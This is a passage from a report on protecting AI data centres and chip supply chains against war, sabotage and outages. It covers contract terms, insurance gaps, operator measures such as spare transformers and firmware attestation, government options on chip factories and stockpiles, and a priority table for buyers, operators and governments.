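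Contract terms negotiated before signing can help. DLA Piper recommends audit rights, continuity obligations, clear liability, and exit or "step-in" rights, which let a customer take over a failing service. The most valuable terms against the loss of a region are reserved accelerators in a named second region and prompt notice when the supplier moves or its cloud company advises customers to leave. These terms take legal time to negotiate and probably raise the price, and a small buyer may not get them. A supplier may also invoke force majeure, as Oracle did in New Mexico. Rogers thinks cloud companies' compensation is highly unlikely to cover even the cloud bill, let alone the lost business.

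### What insurance pays for

Standard property and liability policies typically exclude war and terrorism, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*. The Gulf strikes cost Amazon about $150 million in customer credits, and Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* says insurance did not cover the damage. It bases this on an insurance specialist's remark that policies typically exclude war, so Amazon may have had separate cover.

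Specialist policies can fill the gap. Political risk insurance can cover war damage, seizure of property and a government's ban on imports or exports, according to Covington (2026). But buyers need to get it before the danger is obvious. According to figures from the insurance broker Aon, reported by Hoffman (2026) in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, $100 million of cover cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million a year afterwards. The most cover that a data centre developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

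Traditional insurance policies usually pay only when there is physical damage, and many outages involve none. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden calls this a "huge uninsured gap" in The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*. After 18 months of looking, he had found only three insurers close to a solution. Insurers are developing parametric cover, which pays an agreed sum when a measurable event happens, such as a power cut that lasts longer than a set time.

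A cloud customer should look for contingent business interruption cover, which can pay when a supplier's failure stops the customer's work, as Hunton's *When the Cloud Goes Down* explains. Some policies cover only hacking, and most exclude losses during an initial waiting period. Under a 24-hour waiting period, a customer who lost email for the full 36 hours in November could claim for 12 hours at most. An outage caused by a damaged pipeline or power line may need separate "dependent property" cover, according to McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*.

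The largest sites are also too expensive to insure fully. The biggest packages cover up to $8.5 billion on projects worth up to $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. Even with a payout, operators may be unable to buy accelerators or transformers during a shortage.

### What operators can do

The costs and times in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

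| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost | Time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformer | Fire or fault in the main one | Millions of dollars, less if shared | Two years or more to order | Installation time |
| Spare pumps | Loss of coolant flow | Small beside the value of the chips | Weeks to months | Burst pipes, faulty controls |
| On-site power | Loss of the grid | High | Months for batteries, years for large turbines | Fuel supply, generator faults |
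| Separate control networks | Remote attack on power or cooling | Engineering time, slower maintenance | Months | Insiders and visiting contractors |
| Signed firmware and attestation | Altered software | Mostly staff time | Months | Flaws in genuine firmware |
| Incoming inspection | Tampering in transit | Staff time for each delivery | Weeks | Changes inside a chip |
| Second chip brand | Design flaw or shortage at one designer | Rewriting and retesting software | Months to a year | A halt at a shared manufacturer |
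| Site hardening | Sabotage and small drones | Low at the design stage, higher later | Months | Missiles, and power lines outside the fence |

Because transformers take so long to arrive, an operator should order a spare with the original or share one with other sites. The spare must be kept far enough from the original that one fire cannot destroy both.

A common standard for the most resilient sites is 2N, which means two of everything. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, applies this standard to AI hardware too. Duplicating the pumps is affordable, but duplicating the accelerators doubles the cost of the most expensive equipment, and one fire could destroy both sets if they are in the same building. For pumps and chillers, one spare for every ten in use adds only a tenth to the cost.

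Spares and backups can share a weakness. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises operators to check whether redundant systems depend on the same vendor, firmware, substation, fibre route or water source. It also recommends turning off remote access by default, separating the power and cooling networks from other networks, and testing whether the site can run safely without its vendors or an outside connection. These steps would have made the French supermarket attack much harder.

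Remote attestation lets an operator check what software a machine is running without trusting the machine's own report:

1. A security chip in the server holds a private key that never leaves it. The manufacturer issues a certificate for that key.
2. As the server starts, each program calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next program before running it. The chip combines this with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, fingerprint). Changing any program changes the final value.
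3. The operator's checking service sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the final value together. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot replay an old answer.
5. The checking service compares the value with a list of approved ones. If it finds no match, it can refuse to give the server any work or the key to an encrypted model.

Attestation can check all 10,000 servers in a delivery, not just a random sample opened for inspection. But approved firmware can still contain a flaw like the one in AMI's controllers, and attestation would not normally reveal an extra component on the board. It also creates a new dependence, since healthy servers may not start if the checking service fails or if staff update the firmware without updating the list of approved firmware.

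Buying two brands of chip helps when one brand's chips are flawed or in short supply, and it gives the buyer some bargaining power. But it does little against a halt at TSMC unless Samsung or Intel makes one brand's chips, and even then both brands would depend on ASML and, in most cases, on the same three HBM makers.

Hardening a site is cheapest before construction. WilmerHale suggests protecting or moving exposed cooling, power and generator equipment, and the UAE is considering spreading its planned AI campus across several sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. American Security Project estimates that the United States needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing. The $2 billion figure is weak because it comes from a property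 broker's guide to data centre construction costs.

### What governments can do

New factories outside Taiwan address the largest chokepoint, but slowly. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The factory makes 4-nanometre chips, including processors for Nvidia's Blackwell. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Asked for a schedule, C.C. Wei said the timing would depend on the market.

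Taiwan will remain the centre of TSMC's production for years. Over 90% of the company's capacity is there, according to SemiAnalysis, and it is building another 13 advanced factories and packaging plants on the island. TSMC also plans a 3-nanometre factory in Japan. Its German factory, to which Germany is contributing up to €5 billion, will make older types of chip for cars and industrial equipment, so it will add almost nothing to the supply of accelerators.

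TrendForce reports that many of the chips TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Asia for advanced packaging. TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, and the American company Amkor is building another nearby. Until these plants open, a war that closed the Taiwanese packaging lines could leave many of Arizona's processors unfinished. Even after they open, most HBM would still come from South Korea.

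Governments and customers both pay for foreign chip factories. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants in 2024. TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. At the second quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion, a reduction of 2 to 3 points is about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion per quarter.

A stockpile of accelerators would lose its value fast. If a government stored a tenth of today's installed computing power, and the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the reserve would be 4% of the total after one year and 1.6% after two. The chips would also sit idle while AI companies were short of them. Gallium is a much better candidate, because factories need little of it and it keeps for years. Transformers keep well too, but a national reserve would need a few standard sizes, and most large sites order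 custom ones.

Security standards cost governments little, but operators have to pay to meet them. The American Security Project wants the US government to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector and set minimum standards for them. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee 2025), a report for the think tank New America, recommends that governments concentrate on incentives for operators. Standards take years, as NERC's rules for large electricity users have shown. They can improve security at the worst-protected sites, but they do not increase the supply of spare parts.

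Restricting Chinese components is the hardest choice, because it is meant to prevent sabotage but can make shortages worse. The American Security Project lists Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, optical links and liquid cooling parts to American technology companies. Banning all of them at once would lengthen the wait for new equipment, and China could respond with export controls on minerals, as it has before. A narrower rule would begin with equipment that has a remote connection or updatable firmware, such as inverters and cooling controllers. Restrictions on pipes and metal plates, which are much harder to use for sabotage, can wait until other suppliers have grown.

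### Is it worth spending heavily on rare events?

Technology companies, including some of the richest in the world, can balk at the cost of full insurance and carry much of the risk themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*. Karen Clark, whose firm models catastrophe risks, says developers are "betting on the probability" that one of the worst tornadoes will not hit their site.

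Duplicating a cluster often costs far more than the losses it would prevent. The developer in the previous section expects to lose an average of $750,000 a year from a destroyed transformer. If a duplicate cluster cost $500 million and lasted five years, it would cost $100 million a year, more than 130 times as much. Spending that money on better software would probably prevent more downtime, since software faults are frequent.

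This argument is strong against duplicate clusters but weak against cheaper measures. A company with dozens of sites can absorb the loss of one, but losing the transformer could bankrupt the developer, so a share in a spare is worth the price. A company that chooses to carry its own risk also makes that choice for its customers. If a hospital's diagnostic system stops, patients bear some of the harm without having had a say in the decision.

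It is usually worth paying to be ready to move to another cloud region, but not to keep a complete idle copy there. Most AWS customers in Bahrain waited until the danger was visible and still moved in time, but only because they had somewhere to go and enough time to get there. Waiting worked less well elsewhere. Customers in the UAE had two zones fail at once, and anyone who waited to buy war insurance faced a price 20 times higher.

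### Where to start

| Organisation | First | Next | Last, if at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service buyer | A manual procedure that staff have practised, and its own copy of its data | Contract terms on notice and regions | A second provider, for services that cannot stop for a day |
| Cloud customer | A copy of the data in another country | Tested failover with reserved accelerators for critical services | A second cloud company |
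| Operator | Control systems cut off from the internet, and spare pumps | A shared spare transformer, hardening and attestation | A duplicate site |
| Government | Packaging plants beside the new chip factories | Mineral reserves, and standards for equipment with remote access | A stockpile of accelerators |
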